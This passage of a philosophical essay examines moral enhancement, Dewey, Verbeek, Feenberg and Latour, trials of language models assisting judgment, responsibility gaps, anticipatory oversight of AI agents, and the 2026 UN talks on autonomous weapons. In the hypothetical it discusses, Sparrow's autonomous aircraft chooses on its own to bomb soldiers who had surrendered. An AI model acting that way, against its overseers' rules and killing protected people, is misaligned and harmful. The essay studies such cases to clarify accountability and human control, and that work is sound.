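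Harris had worried about side effects of this kind. He doubted that a treatment could weaken people's aversion to the innocent without also weakening their aversion to the wicked. Someone who felt no strong aversion to a man who had tortured her friend would hardly be a better person. He also argued that racism rests largely on false beliefs, which education can correct. Education, legislation and public disapproval, he argued, had greatly reduced racism over the previous century.

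Harris's best-known objection is about freedom. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that people who cannot choose to do wrong deserve no credit for doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that a thoroughly decent person finds some crimes psychologically impossible, and nobody thinks she is unfree. If her upbringing can make her like that without taking away her freedom, they see no reason why a treatment could not do the same. Thomas Douglas adds in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that people who are capable of being good often fail to be, so they may still benefit from help.

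This answers Harris on better motives, but it does not justify everything Persson and Savulescu have proposed. They have also imagined a God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and stops those that would lead to atrocities. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue that it would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom lost. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything that denies people the chance to choose to be good can be a moral enhancement. The machine would not count as one on Douglas's definition, which requires better motives, since a would-be murderer might keep his motives and only be stopped from acting on them. But that does not make it wrong to stop him, just as it is not wrong to lock cockpit doors because hijackers' motives stay the same.

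Persson and Savulescu originally argued that moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, because the people most likely to cause Ultimate Harm are the least likely to volunteer. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* reports that their later work has moved away from compulsion. The change makes the proposal less frightening but much less effective against the few people most likely to cause such harm.

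Compulsion would also require somebody to enforce it. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, raises the difficulty that the people who choose and administer the remedy would have the same moral defects as everyone else. A defect does not always prevent someone from choosing a remedy for it. An alcoholic may ask for a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, because he wants to stop, and he takes the drug himself. A ministry that treats a whole population, however, might have different purposes, such as making citizens more obedient.

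### Vallor's technomoral virtues

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), wants people to improve their characters through practice. She draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to describe twelve "technomoral" virtues, including honesty, self-control, humility, courage and empathy. Most are old virtues adapted to new conditions. She argues that fixed rules are not enough because new technology makes the future too hard to predict, so people need habits that help them respond well to situations nobody foresaw.

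Suppose a manager can buy software that searches employees' messages for signs of discontent, and the company has no rule about it. If she is honest, she will not use it secretly. Empathy will help her imagine working under it, and she may need courage to tell her boss that she will not buy it. Guardini gave much less detail than this about what training in the use of power might involve.

However, people acquire virtues slowly, by practising them and learning from the results. Software can reach millions of homes in a few months, so Vallor's remedy may also come late. And nobody can learn to avoid human extinction by trial and error. The virtues she recommends would do most good among people who already want to act well, such as engineers and officials, and least among terrorists. Even the well-meaning manager will find it easier to refuse the software if the law protects the privacy of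 employees' messages.

### Wider concern without new genes

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), reject the idea that evolution has restricted people to a morality for small groups. Over the past three centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, given women legal rights and forbidden cruelty to animals. People extended their concern to strangers, and even to animals that could never return the favour, far too quickly for genetic change to explain it.

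Buchanan and Powell think human morality is flexible, much as some water fleas grow a protective helmet only if they detect predators while young. People tend to limit their concern to their own group when they face disease, violence or fierce competition from outsiders, and can extend it when they are secure. Their remedy is therefore to build institutions that keep people safe and make it easier to treat strangers fairly. Their theory also implies that the gains are fragile, since a war, an epidemic or a politician who persuades people that foreigners carry disease could reverse them.

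This is strong evidence that the reach of human concern is not biologically fixed, but it does not show that concern has widened enough. Moral progress of this kind also changes the majority more than the few people who might want to cause a catastrophe, though a more humane majority may give fewer people a grievance. Francis fairly warns that law is not enough where the culture is corrupt. But American courts and legislatures ended legal segregation while many white citizens still supported it, and attitudes changed a good deal afterwards.

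### What would count as evidence of a lag

If morality lagged behind power, one would expect people to make less use of new opportunities to help. Official aid from rich countries fell from about 0.5 per cent of their national income in the early 1960s to about 0.3 per cent in 2024, although they had become much richer. This supports the idea that generosity has lagged. But the criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that homicide in England fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century. Stronger courts and police may explain part of this fall, so it does not show that English people's characters improved by that much.

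No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but this is only limited evidence that people can handle them. If the risk of nuclear war had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of eighty years without one would have been about 0.02 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been about 45 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a very high risk, but very weak evidence against one that would still be likely to end in disaster within a few generations.

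Nobody can directly compare how fast morality and power have grown. The largest Soviet bomb, tested in 1961, was more than 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima sixteen years earlier, but it makes no sense to ask how many times more conscientious people had become in that period. Car designers face a similar mismatch, since a car going twice as fast needs about four times the distance to brake. They deal with it easily by asking whether the car will stop in time, rather than whether brakes have improved as quickly as engines.

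The corresponding question is whether people's present motives, laws and safeguards keep the risk of catastrophe at a level they could reasonably accept. By that test, people might be morally better than any earlier generation and still not good enough for the power they now have. They might also be no better than their ancestors but fairly safe, if very few of them could get hold of the most dangerous technologies.

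## The case that judgement grows with the tools people use

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people mostly did not know what being good would require, though asking whether they are good enough for their power assumes that they do. In *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he wrote of goods that people lack "the will to know what they are" more than the will to act on those they already know. He thought people had become good at finding means by investigating them, and could become better at choosing ends in much the same way.

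### Dewey on finding out what is worth wanting

Dewey thought that beliefs about values were in roughly the same state as beliefs about nature before the scientific revolution. Some people appealed to eternal standards and others counted whatever they enjoyed as good, but neither group investigated. He argued that calling something edible predicts what it will do inside the body, while saying that it has been eaten only reports an event. Similarly, desiring something does not make it desirable. To judge whether it is desirable, people have to find out what it depends on and what follows from it.

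Suppose a school gives every pupil a tablet, and the pupils and their parents like it. Dewey would treat their approval as a reason to examine the tablets' effects. The teachers might find that marks have gone up and that the dining hall has gone quiet. They may then realise that they valued the noise, although nobody had listed it among the school's aims, and so learn something about their ends by studying a means.

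Dewey regarded moral principles as hypotheses that people should revise if acting on them turns out badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he gave up the search for a supreme principle and looked instead for a method of improving value judgements. He thought most serious moral conflicts are between two good things, so no ranking drawn up in advance could settle them. Dewey recalled Plato's point that a doctor may know how to heal a man without knowing whether it is better for the man to be healed, whereas Aristotle held that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal.

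An obvious difficulty is that people cannot tell from consequences alone whether they are good or bad. The teachers must already think that a silent dining hall is a loss. Dewey could answer that they rely on this belief for now and may test it later, as a chemist relies on a thermometer during one experiment and checks it in another. This approach works well among people who agree about most things. It would have helped less in the dispute over the power station at Rheinau, where both sides could foresee the consequences fairly well but disagreed about what the river was worth.

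Dewey thought that knowledge of society would inevitably lag far behind physical knowledge, because social life is much more complicated. But he blamed much of the trouble on philosophers and religious teachers, who had taught people to keep values away from experimental inquiry. He also warned that new conditions can break up old institutions from outside, and that insisting the old standards are adequate makes this more likely.

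### Verbeek's ultrasound scan

Dewey's inquirers use tools to answer their questions. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, adds that tools help determine which questions people face. He calls this mediation, and his example is the scans that Dutch health services offered to every pregnant woman. The first, at about eleven weeks, included a measurement of the fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at twenty weeks, was used to check for other defects while the pregnancy could still be legally ended.

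The scanner enlarges the fetus and shows it apart from the woman's body, so the parents see a separate person. They also see a possible patient, with measurements and risks. Verbeek concludes that the scan turns expecting a child into "choosing a child". Refusing the scan is now a choice too, and other people may call it irresponsible.

Ultrasound thus presents parents with a decision and gives them some of the information they need to make it. The neck measurement yielded only a probability. To be certain, a woman needed amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, which Verbeek says caused a miscarriage in about 1 case in 250. If the scan put the risk of Down's syndrome at 1 in 400, then testing 10,000 such women would find about 25 affected fetuses and cause about 40 miscarriages, nearly all of healthy fetuses. A couple who understand this may use the scan only to learn the due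 date, or accept an estimate of the risk and prepare for it without amniocentesis. Verbeek, following Michel Foucault, thinks freedom consists in dealing deliberately with such influences, since nobody can escape them.

He also cites the history of anaesthesia. Critics at first condemned it on moral and theological grounds, but today a surgeon who operated without it would be acting very wrongly. This shows that moral standards change with technology, but not that they improve. The contented citizens of *Brave New World* have also adapted their standards to their drug, and Winner's reverse adaptation would look like progress to anyone who had undergone it. Anaesthesia is a better case because people can defend the change by pointing to the pain it prevents, which mattered before anaesthesia was invented.

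Later Dutch practice supports Dewey more directly. Since 2017, all pregnant women in the Netherlands have been able to have a blood test that detects Down's syndrome much more reliably. As a result, far fewer need amniocentesis. Doctors saw what was wrong with the earlier procedure and replaced it, though parents still have to decide what to do with the test result.

A more political problem is who controls the scan. Some laws require a woman to have a scan and be shown the images before she can have an abortion. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* argues that these laws compel her to see the fetus as a being for whom she is responsible. They give her very little say in the technology's moral significance, although Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021) maintains that everyone who designs or uses a technology has some.

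### Feenberg on changing the design

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg studied how people with little say over a technology gain more. He argued that designs contain social choices which later generations mistake for plain engineering. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the boilers of American steamboats often exploded, and the owners resisted paying for safer ones. Congress did not impose effective rules until 1852, by which time about 5,000 people had died in steamboat accidents, according to Feenberg. Engineers now take it for granted that a boiler must be safe to count as properly designed.

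Users can also give a technology a new purpose. In the early 1980s the French telephone authority began handing out small terminals called Minitels, mainly so that people could look up phone numbers and other information. Many people preferred to use them to message strangers, which became one of the network's main attractions. Feenberg's other well-known example is the American AIDS patients who demanded a part in designing drug trials and won earlier access to experimental medicines.

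These cases count against Ellul, because people outside the technical professions changed the experts' goals. But public redesign depends on people discovering that they share a problem, and some technologies make this difficult. Everyone could see that a boiler had exploded, and AIDS patients could find one another and organise. Someone who was turned down for a loan because of a bank's computer model may never learn that thousands of others were turned down for the same bad reason.

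### Latour against restraint

In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein flees his laboratory as soon as his creature comes to life. Bruno Latour's *Love Your Monsters* (2012) argues that Frankenstein's crime was abandoning the creature, not making it. The creature says it was good until its maker left it alone. Latour thought modern people had made the same mistake. They expected technology to free them from nature, and when it entangled them with nature more closely, many environmentalists wanted to withdraw. He considered unintended consequences entirely normal and wanted people to stay and deal with them.

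Latour disagreed with Jonas, who wanted people to hold back where they could not foresee the effects. Latour supported the precautionary principle, but he did not think it required people to abstain. In the 1980s, while French officials waited for experts to agree before acting, hundreds of patients received blood contaminated with the AIDS virus. He concluded from this that governments should act before they are certain and then follow the consequences "all the way".

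Jonas's model of responsibility is the care of a newborn baby, and Latour similarly asks people to look after their technologies as they would their children. But Jonas was thinking of vulnerable human beings, not machines. The maker of a machine also owes something to the people it may injure and, unlike a parent, sometimes ought to destroy what he has made.

Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, finds that Jonas and Latour had much in common, including a concern for care and caution, but disagreed about who should decide what to preserve. Jonas relied on an elite that could perceive what human beings ought to be. Latour thought this amounted to obeying nature, and wanted a democracy in which scientists and other representatives would speak for rivers, animals and bacteria as well. Chacón Aguirre adds that Latour's later work moved away from calls to modernise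 without limits.

Shelley's story also gives Jonas some support. Frankenstein begins to make the companion his creature asks for, but tears it apart because he fears that the pair's offspring would be a curse on "everlasting generations", a fear close to Jonas's own. The creature then murders Frankenstein's closest friend and his bride, so Frankenstein's restraint also leads to deaths.

Clive Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, replies to Latour by rewriting the plot of *Frankenstein*. In his version the real creator is Frankenstein's teacher, Professor Waldman, who stays, delighted with the monster, and makes more of them to increase his power. Hamilton argues that oil and seed companies already attend closely to their technologies, and that the trouble lies in what they want from them. He also objects that some unintended consequences kill people or wipe out species, which later care cannot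 reverse. He calls for a pause before rushing to another technical solution.

The history of chlorofluorocarbons suggests that care and restraint can go together. Manufacturers replaced many of these gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those back as well. This is the patient attention that Latour recommended, and much of it involved giving things up. The two positions lead to different conclusions when giving something up later will not help. Plutonium from reactors will need care for much longer than any government has lasted, so nobody alive today can honestly promise to provide it to the end.

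### What happens when machines assist

Verbeek's approach also applies to the algorithms that choose what people see online. Longo (2025), in *Algorithmically mediated judgment*, argues that these algorithms mediate the relations between people and the world from which judgements arise. He rejects the common view that they undermine or eliminate human judgement. His case study is TikTok videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A woman whose feed fills with these videos may come to see her own past differently, and public discussion of the condition changes too. Longo thinks algorithms play both productive and disruptive parts in this.

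Longo's account covers both the woman who finally understands her difficulties and the woman who mistakes ordinary forgetfulness for a disorder. In 2025 Vasileia Karasavva and colleagues had clinical psychologists check the hundred most popular TikTok videos about ADHD, and fewer than half of the claims about symptoms matched the diagnostic criteria. Judgement may well survive in a changed form, as Longo says, but still be worse than before.

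Other researchers have tested whether people decide better with a machine's help. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a language model that acted as a mediator. In one experiment, groups of five people in Britain wrote down their opinions on public policy questions. The model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, then revised the favourite after members criticised it. A sixth participant did the same job unaided. Group members preferred the model's statements 56 per cent of the time. Across the project, which involved more than 5,000 people, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

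The human mediators were not professionals, and a good professional might have outperformed the model. Participants also dealt with the mediator rather than with one another. Arendt wanted people to imagine other standpoints for themselves, but here participants left most of that to the model. The result is useful to a council that needs a policy its residents can accept, but it is little evidence of whether those residents came to understand their neighbours.

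Forecasting is easier to score, because events show who was right. In a trial published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions. One group could consult a language model instructed to reason like an expert forecaster, and a second could consult one instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. Both groups were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group, which had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. The first group did better than the second only when the researchers left out one unusual question. Perhaps talking a problem through helps even when the model reasons poorly, or perhaps even the overconfident model made better forecasts than most participants, who sensibly copied them.

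Ethan Goh and colleagues came closer to testing judgement in the full sense in a 2025 trial with 92 doctors. The doctors read five cases and said what they would do next for each patient, a question that often has no single right answer. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual reference sources, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. The models in all these trials are now well out of date. Newer models may help people more, but may also leave people with less to contribute.

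None of these trials tested whether people judged better once the machine was gone. Go provides some evidence that they can. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves improved markedly after a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and the professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before. They may have memorised some of this from the programs, but the players themselves have still changed. However, Go is unusually well suited to learning, because every game has a clear winner and mistakes don't endanger anyone.

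### The reply: learning needs survivors

Dewey's method requires people to experience the consequences of their actions and still be able to learn from them. The hydrogen bomb that made the Japanese fishermen ill in 1954 produced an explosion of fifteen megatons instead of the expected six or so, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. They learned from the error and did not repeat it, but one of the fishermen died. When the harm falls on later generations, the people who could learn from it in time do not experience it.

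Experience is also a poor guide to rare disasters. If people use a technology n times without a catastrophe, they can be about 95 per cent confident only that the risk per use is below 3/n, because

(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

when n is large. A thousand safe uses therefore show that the risk is probably below 3 in 1,000. To establish in this way that it is below one in a million, people would need three million safe uses, all much alike and independent of one another. If a single failure could end human history, three million trials is an absurd way to find out.

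In *The Supremacy of Method*, another chapter of the same book, Dewey complained of people's impatience to do something at once and described intelligence as making direct action indirect. An engineer who tests a model of a bridge acts indirectly in this sense, as does an air force that investigates a false alarm. Such methods have made boilers and medicines much safer. They work less well when a danger appears only once a technology is in widespread use. Testing a few refrigerators, for example, would never have revealed the danger of chlorofluorocarbons.

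A further objection concerns the person who has to answer for the decision. Suppose one of Goh's doctors stops a patient's blood thinner on GPT-4's advice, and the patient has a stroke. The advice may have been sound, and the patient may have had a better chance than with the doctor's unaided opinion. But if the family asks why she stopped the drug, and she can say only that the program is usually right, her decision has improved more than her judgement has. (Whether doctors who rely on such programs also lose skill is a separate matter.)

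Dewey's defenders can fairly point out that doctors have always relied on things they could not fully explain. Few could describe the chemistry of an ordinary blood test. But a competent doctor knows what the test measures and which other conditions can distort the result. If the result misleads her, she can tell the patient's family what she ought to have checked.

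## Who is responsible when no one could foresee or control the outcome

A doctor who misreads a blood test can identify what she should have checked. The makers of a machine that keeps learning after its release may have checked everything anyone could reasonably ask, and the machine may still hurt somebody. Philosophers disagree about whether technical power removes responsibility in such cases or only makes it harder to assign. Responsibility can be hard to assign even when the machinery is as simple as a door.

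### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming the minister ignores how little she may know about her department, while blaming the whole organisation treats the people who objected to a plan like the people who pushed it through. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what she contributed, what she knew and what she could have done. Like Arendt, who refused to excuse officials as cogs, he did not think that other people's involvement removed anyone's responsibility.

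On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The assistant bosun, who should have closed the doors, was asleep. The officer who should have checked that they were closed had left the deck. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and managers had turned down captains' requests for a warning light. In 1990 a manslaughter case against the company collapsed because the prosecution could not show that any one senior person was guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007 to let courts convict a company for the way its senior managers organised its work.

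The people involved in the *Herald* disaster could still be held responsible. Between them, they had the knowledge and control needed to shut the door, and the inquiry could work out what each had failed to do.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with learning machines, everyone's knowledge and control might be too little even when added together. His argument runs roughly as follows:

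1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and had enough control over it.
2. Some machines go on learning in use, so that their behaviour comes to depend on their experience as well as their design.
3. Neither the makers nor the operators of such a machine can foresee or control what it will later do.
4. Therefore nobody can fairly blame the makers or the operators for it.

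Nobody can sensibly blame the machine either, so Matthias thought society must give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

The argument depends on how much people have to foresee. If they must foresee the particular harm, the third premise is often true, but the first is very demanding. It would excuse a man who fires a gun into a crowd without knowing whom he will hit. If they need only foresee that somebody might be hurt in that kind of way, the first premise is reasonable, but the third is usually false. Engineers who cannot predict a machine's next decision can often measure its error rate, restrict what it can do and switch it off. The premise about learning in use matters less than it did in 2004. Most language models learn before release, but nobody can test them on every request they will receive.

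### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. But the aircraft's programmers may have warned the air force that it could choose wrongly, and the commander who sent it did not order the killing. Sparrow thought it made no sense to punish the aircraft, because it could not suffer. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear full responsibility. He concluded that armies should not use them, because a war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

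Real autonomous weapons have part of this independence. Once activated, they attack whatever their sensors match to a description of a target, so the operator may not know exactly what they will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The same is true of a landmine, and few people think this excuses the officer who laid it. An officer who sends a weapon that targets trucks into a district where farmers drive trucks can foresee the kind of mistake it will make. Sparrow's argument is strongest for a machine that forms its own reasons for killing, which these weapons don't do.

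### One rejected nurse and four gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people who speak of "the" responsibility gap are treating four different problems as one. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a hiring system that illustrates the differences. The system scores applicants' recorded interviews by their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and annual evaluations. Neither the applicant nor the employer receives an explanation of the score.

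Suppose a public hospital uses this system to recruit nurses and retrains it every year. The system comes to associate lively faces with good evaluations. An experienced nurse whose face is partly paralysed applies, and her score falls just below the pass mark.

There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame for this. The developers never told the system to penalise paralysis, and the recruitment manager only set the pass mark. There is also a gap in moral accountability, because when the nurse asks the manager why he turned her down, he has no reasons to give her or to reconsider. If councillors then ask whether the hospital discriminates against disabled people and nobody can tell them, public accountability fails too. Before any of this happened, there was also a gap in active responsibility, the forward-looking kind. The developers were thinking about accuracy, and the hospital assumed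 that software was less prejudiced than people, so nobody thought it was their job to test the system on applicants with unusual faces.

These gaps need different remedies. Software that gave reasons for each score would help the nurse and the councillors without identifying a culprit. Giving somebody the duty to test the system might have prevented the harm, and would have made that person blameworthy if she neglected the tests. Even if nobody had that duty, the claim that nobody is culpable is doubtful, because people who set out to score faces ought to remember that not all faces move in the same way.

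### Whether a gap would matter

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap. Holding someone responsible includes several practices, such as demanding reasons, criticising a person's character and imposing a penalty. If one of these is inappropriate after a harm, another may be appropriate, and he thought that some could even be directed at the machine. People can correct a machine or withdraw it from use, but the nurse would hardly feel that the system had answered to her just because the hospital had retrained it.

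In 2022 Peter Königs accepted, for the sake of argument, that responsibility gaps occur, and asked why they should trouble anyone. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 60 of them through drunkenness, speeding or looking at a phone. Self-driving cars replace them and kill 40 people a year, each in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The proportion of deaths for which nobody is to blame has risen from 40 to 100 per cent, but the number is still 40. It would be perverse to return to human drivers, and to 60 more deaths a year, in order to have someone to blame.

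Critics also fear that companies will blame their machines to avoid responsibility. The law can deal with much of this by making owners pay for damage even when they are not at fault, as the keeper of a tiger must pay if it mauls somebody. But compensation does not satisfy everyone. John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people often want to punish someone for a serious harm, and warned that they may pick an unsuitable target when a robot causes it.

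### Blame for the decision to deploy

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that a harm done by an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who let the risk get too high. Either way, there is no blame that ought to fall on someone but cannot. They thought the real danger was a control gap, which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. A company that knowingly releases such a machine is to blame for releasing it, even if it could not foresee which customer would get hurt.

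A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits this account. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but that the software kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The investigators criticised both her and Uber, which they said had assessed risks and supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. In 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

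Nobody had to predict this particular crash to know that pedestrians cross roads in the wrong place. But the problem of many hands returns, because a large group of people designed, tested and approved the car, and the law punished the one sitting in it. Blaming the decision to deploy also doesn't work in every case. If a machine is safer than the people it replaces and its makers have tested it thoroughly, releasing it may be right. In that case, they are not to blame merely because they knew it would sometimes do harm.

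Maximilian Kiener suggested in 2022 that someone could close the gap by choosing to take responsibility. The hospital's director, for example, could announce that she will answer for whatever the system does to applicants. Like a promise, this would give her a new duty, in this case to explain and apologise. Eatherly did something similar when he took responsibility for the bombing of Hiroshima. The director's offer would give the nurse someone to turn to, but it would not make the director guilty. The companies with the most to answer for may also be the least willing to volunteer.

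### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is an attempt to design machines so that these disputes seldom arise. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into a theory with two conditions, building on Fischer and Ravizza's view that control means responding to reasons.

The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, which responds to temperature but not to humidity. If the hospital decides that patience matters more in a nurse than charm, the applicants' scores should change, but they will not if the system is still copying managers who rewarded charm. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and why that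 matters morally. An engineer who knows nothing about discrimination and a manager who knows nothing about the software do not together meet this condition.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision, and an official who signs everything the machine recommends may satisfy neither. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that people should bear responsibility only in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. They describe a car whose makers advertise its autonomy, although its driver must stay alert throughout and the car never checks whether she is. Blaming only her for a crash would break this rule.

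It is harder to say whose reasons a system should track. A weapon that carried out a commander's wish to kill prisoners would track his reasons. Veluwenkamp therefore argues that a system should track good reasons, which count whether or not anyone cares about them. But he recognises that good reasons may apply to everybody, in which case tracking them does not show who in particular is responsible for the system.

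### Setting an agent's terms in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, answer that people's roles give them particular reasons. Their example is the head of a research group who lets an AI agent handle her professional correspondence. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, so if she approved each action she might as well do the work herself. Yet actions that are each defensible can add up to harm. Every meeting the agent declines clashes with something else, but students tend to ask at short notice. By the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students, which she, as their supervisor, would never have wanted.

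Baum and colleagues propose that the person overseeing an agent exercise control beforehand by writing a "normative agenda" for it. The agenda states the agent's purpose, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when no rule applies, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she reads the record of what the agent did, looks for patterns, and revises the agenda. This is close to Robert Goodin's account of forward-looking responsibility.

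If harm occurs anyway, the head of the group owes the people affected an answer, even if she was not at fault. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with offences for which the law requires no guilty intention. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can be answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid. Following Kiener, Baum and colleagues reply that she could have taken precautions earlier against that type of harm. A student who lost her supervision may therefore demand reasons. The head of the group may justify the agenda, or she may admit that it was inadequate but show that she could not reasonably have known. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. If she wrote a good agenda and the agent did not follow it, the agent's provider must answer. Both may be fully answerable for the same harm, since one person's responsibility does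 not reduce another's. Baum and colleagues conclude that people will face an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

This closes the gap in moral accountability but leaves open the one Matthias described. Baum and colleagues agree that nobody is to blame if the agenda was good and the agent worked as it should, but harm followed anyway. Someone still owes an explanation, much as did the man who hit another person during a seizure. Their account also covers only harms that a person's role obliges her to guard against. If nobody's role includes protecting a stranger's interests, the stranger may complain and be told that the harm was outside everyone's duties.

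Baum and colleagues admit that the written agenda and inspection records could create only an appearance of control, and that many people will not have time for regular inspection. They also leave out agents that answer to several people and cases where an institution, rather than a person, is in charge. Their account therefore does not yet cover organisations such as hospitals and armies, where the problem of many hands is most serious. They say that if current systems cannot meet the account's requirements, people should postpone using them where the risk is high. Deploying them anyway in those cases would be the wrong act.

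### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed control over autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible set of rules. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement, but Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final version no longer mentions predictability, explainability or traceability, which are close to what the tracing condition requires. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a later meeting that the text is still based on a requirement that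 people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

The agreed words can cover very different practices. Russia told the same meeting that each state should decide what form human control takes. Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The last point is philosophically defensible, since tracking and tracing do not require constant direct control either, but a state could say the same about a weapon that nobody understands.

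The convention's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 with member states agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument within two years (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). They left open whether it would be legally binding, and the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (Cyprus Mail, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had voiced support for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

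Governments disagree about gaps in responsibility much as philosophers do. In March, Reuters (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and some other countries thought existing law was sufficient, while others wanted new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in humanitarian law, which places duties on states and individuals but not on machines. Each side is right about a different kind of responsibility. A state can owe compensation for what its forces do even if no individual is guilty. But war crimes generally require intention or knowledge, so a court might acquit a commander who neither wanted nor expected his weapon to fire on people who had surrendered.

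Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes the draft's principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and adds that people can bear it meaningfully only if they have meaningful control. The principle alone does not settle which person is responsible. A treaty prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons, which the Red Cross wants, would be more useful than the principle. If it made using such a weapon an offence, a court could convict the commander for sending the weapon, without having to show that he foresaw whom it would kill.

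### Cases that would settle the matter

Most of the harms in this dispute are not evidence of a culpability gap, because somebody neglected an obvious precaution. Uber's designers could have allowed for people crossing the road, and the hospital could have tested its system on disabled applicants. Showing that a gap exists would require a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, caused by a machine that its makers had tested as well as anyone could and that its users had good reason to use.

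Meeting these conditions is not enough to create the kind of gap that worried Sparrow. The machine must also do something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. The chemists who developed chlorofluorocarbons in 1928 may have met all the earlier conditions, but people generally regard the damage to the ozone layer as a terrible mistake rather than a crime for which no one is responsible. The clearest example of such a gap, Sparrow's aircraft, is imaginary.

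If an autonomous military aircraft killed soldiers who had surrendered, their families could receive a full explanation, an apology, compensation and a guarantee that the army had withdrawn the aircraft. Tigard and Königs would expect nothing important to be missing. Sparrow would say that the soldiers had been murdered but that there was no murderer. The families' wish for a culprit would not prove that something was missing, since people also look for someone to blame after earthquakes. They would need to explain why these deaths call for a guilty person when deaths in an earthquake do not. The best reason is that somebody chose to let a machine decide whom to kill. But if that choice was wrong, whoever made it is to blame, and there is no responsibility gap. The gap remains only if it was right to hand over the decision, which is much harder to show for killing people than for driving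 a car.

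## Whether people can judge what fast machines do

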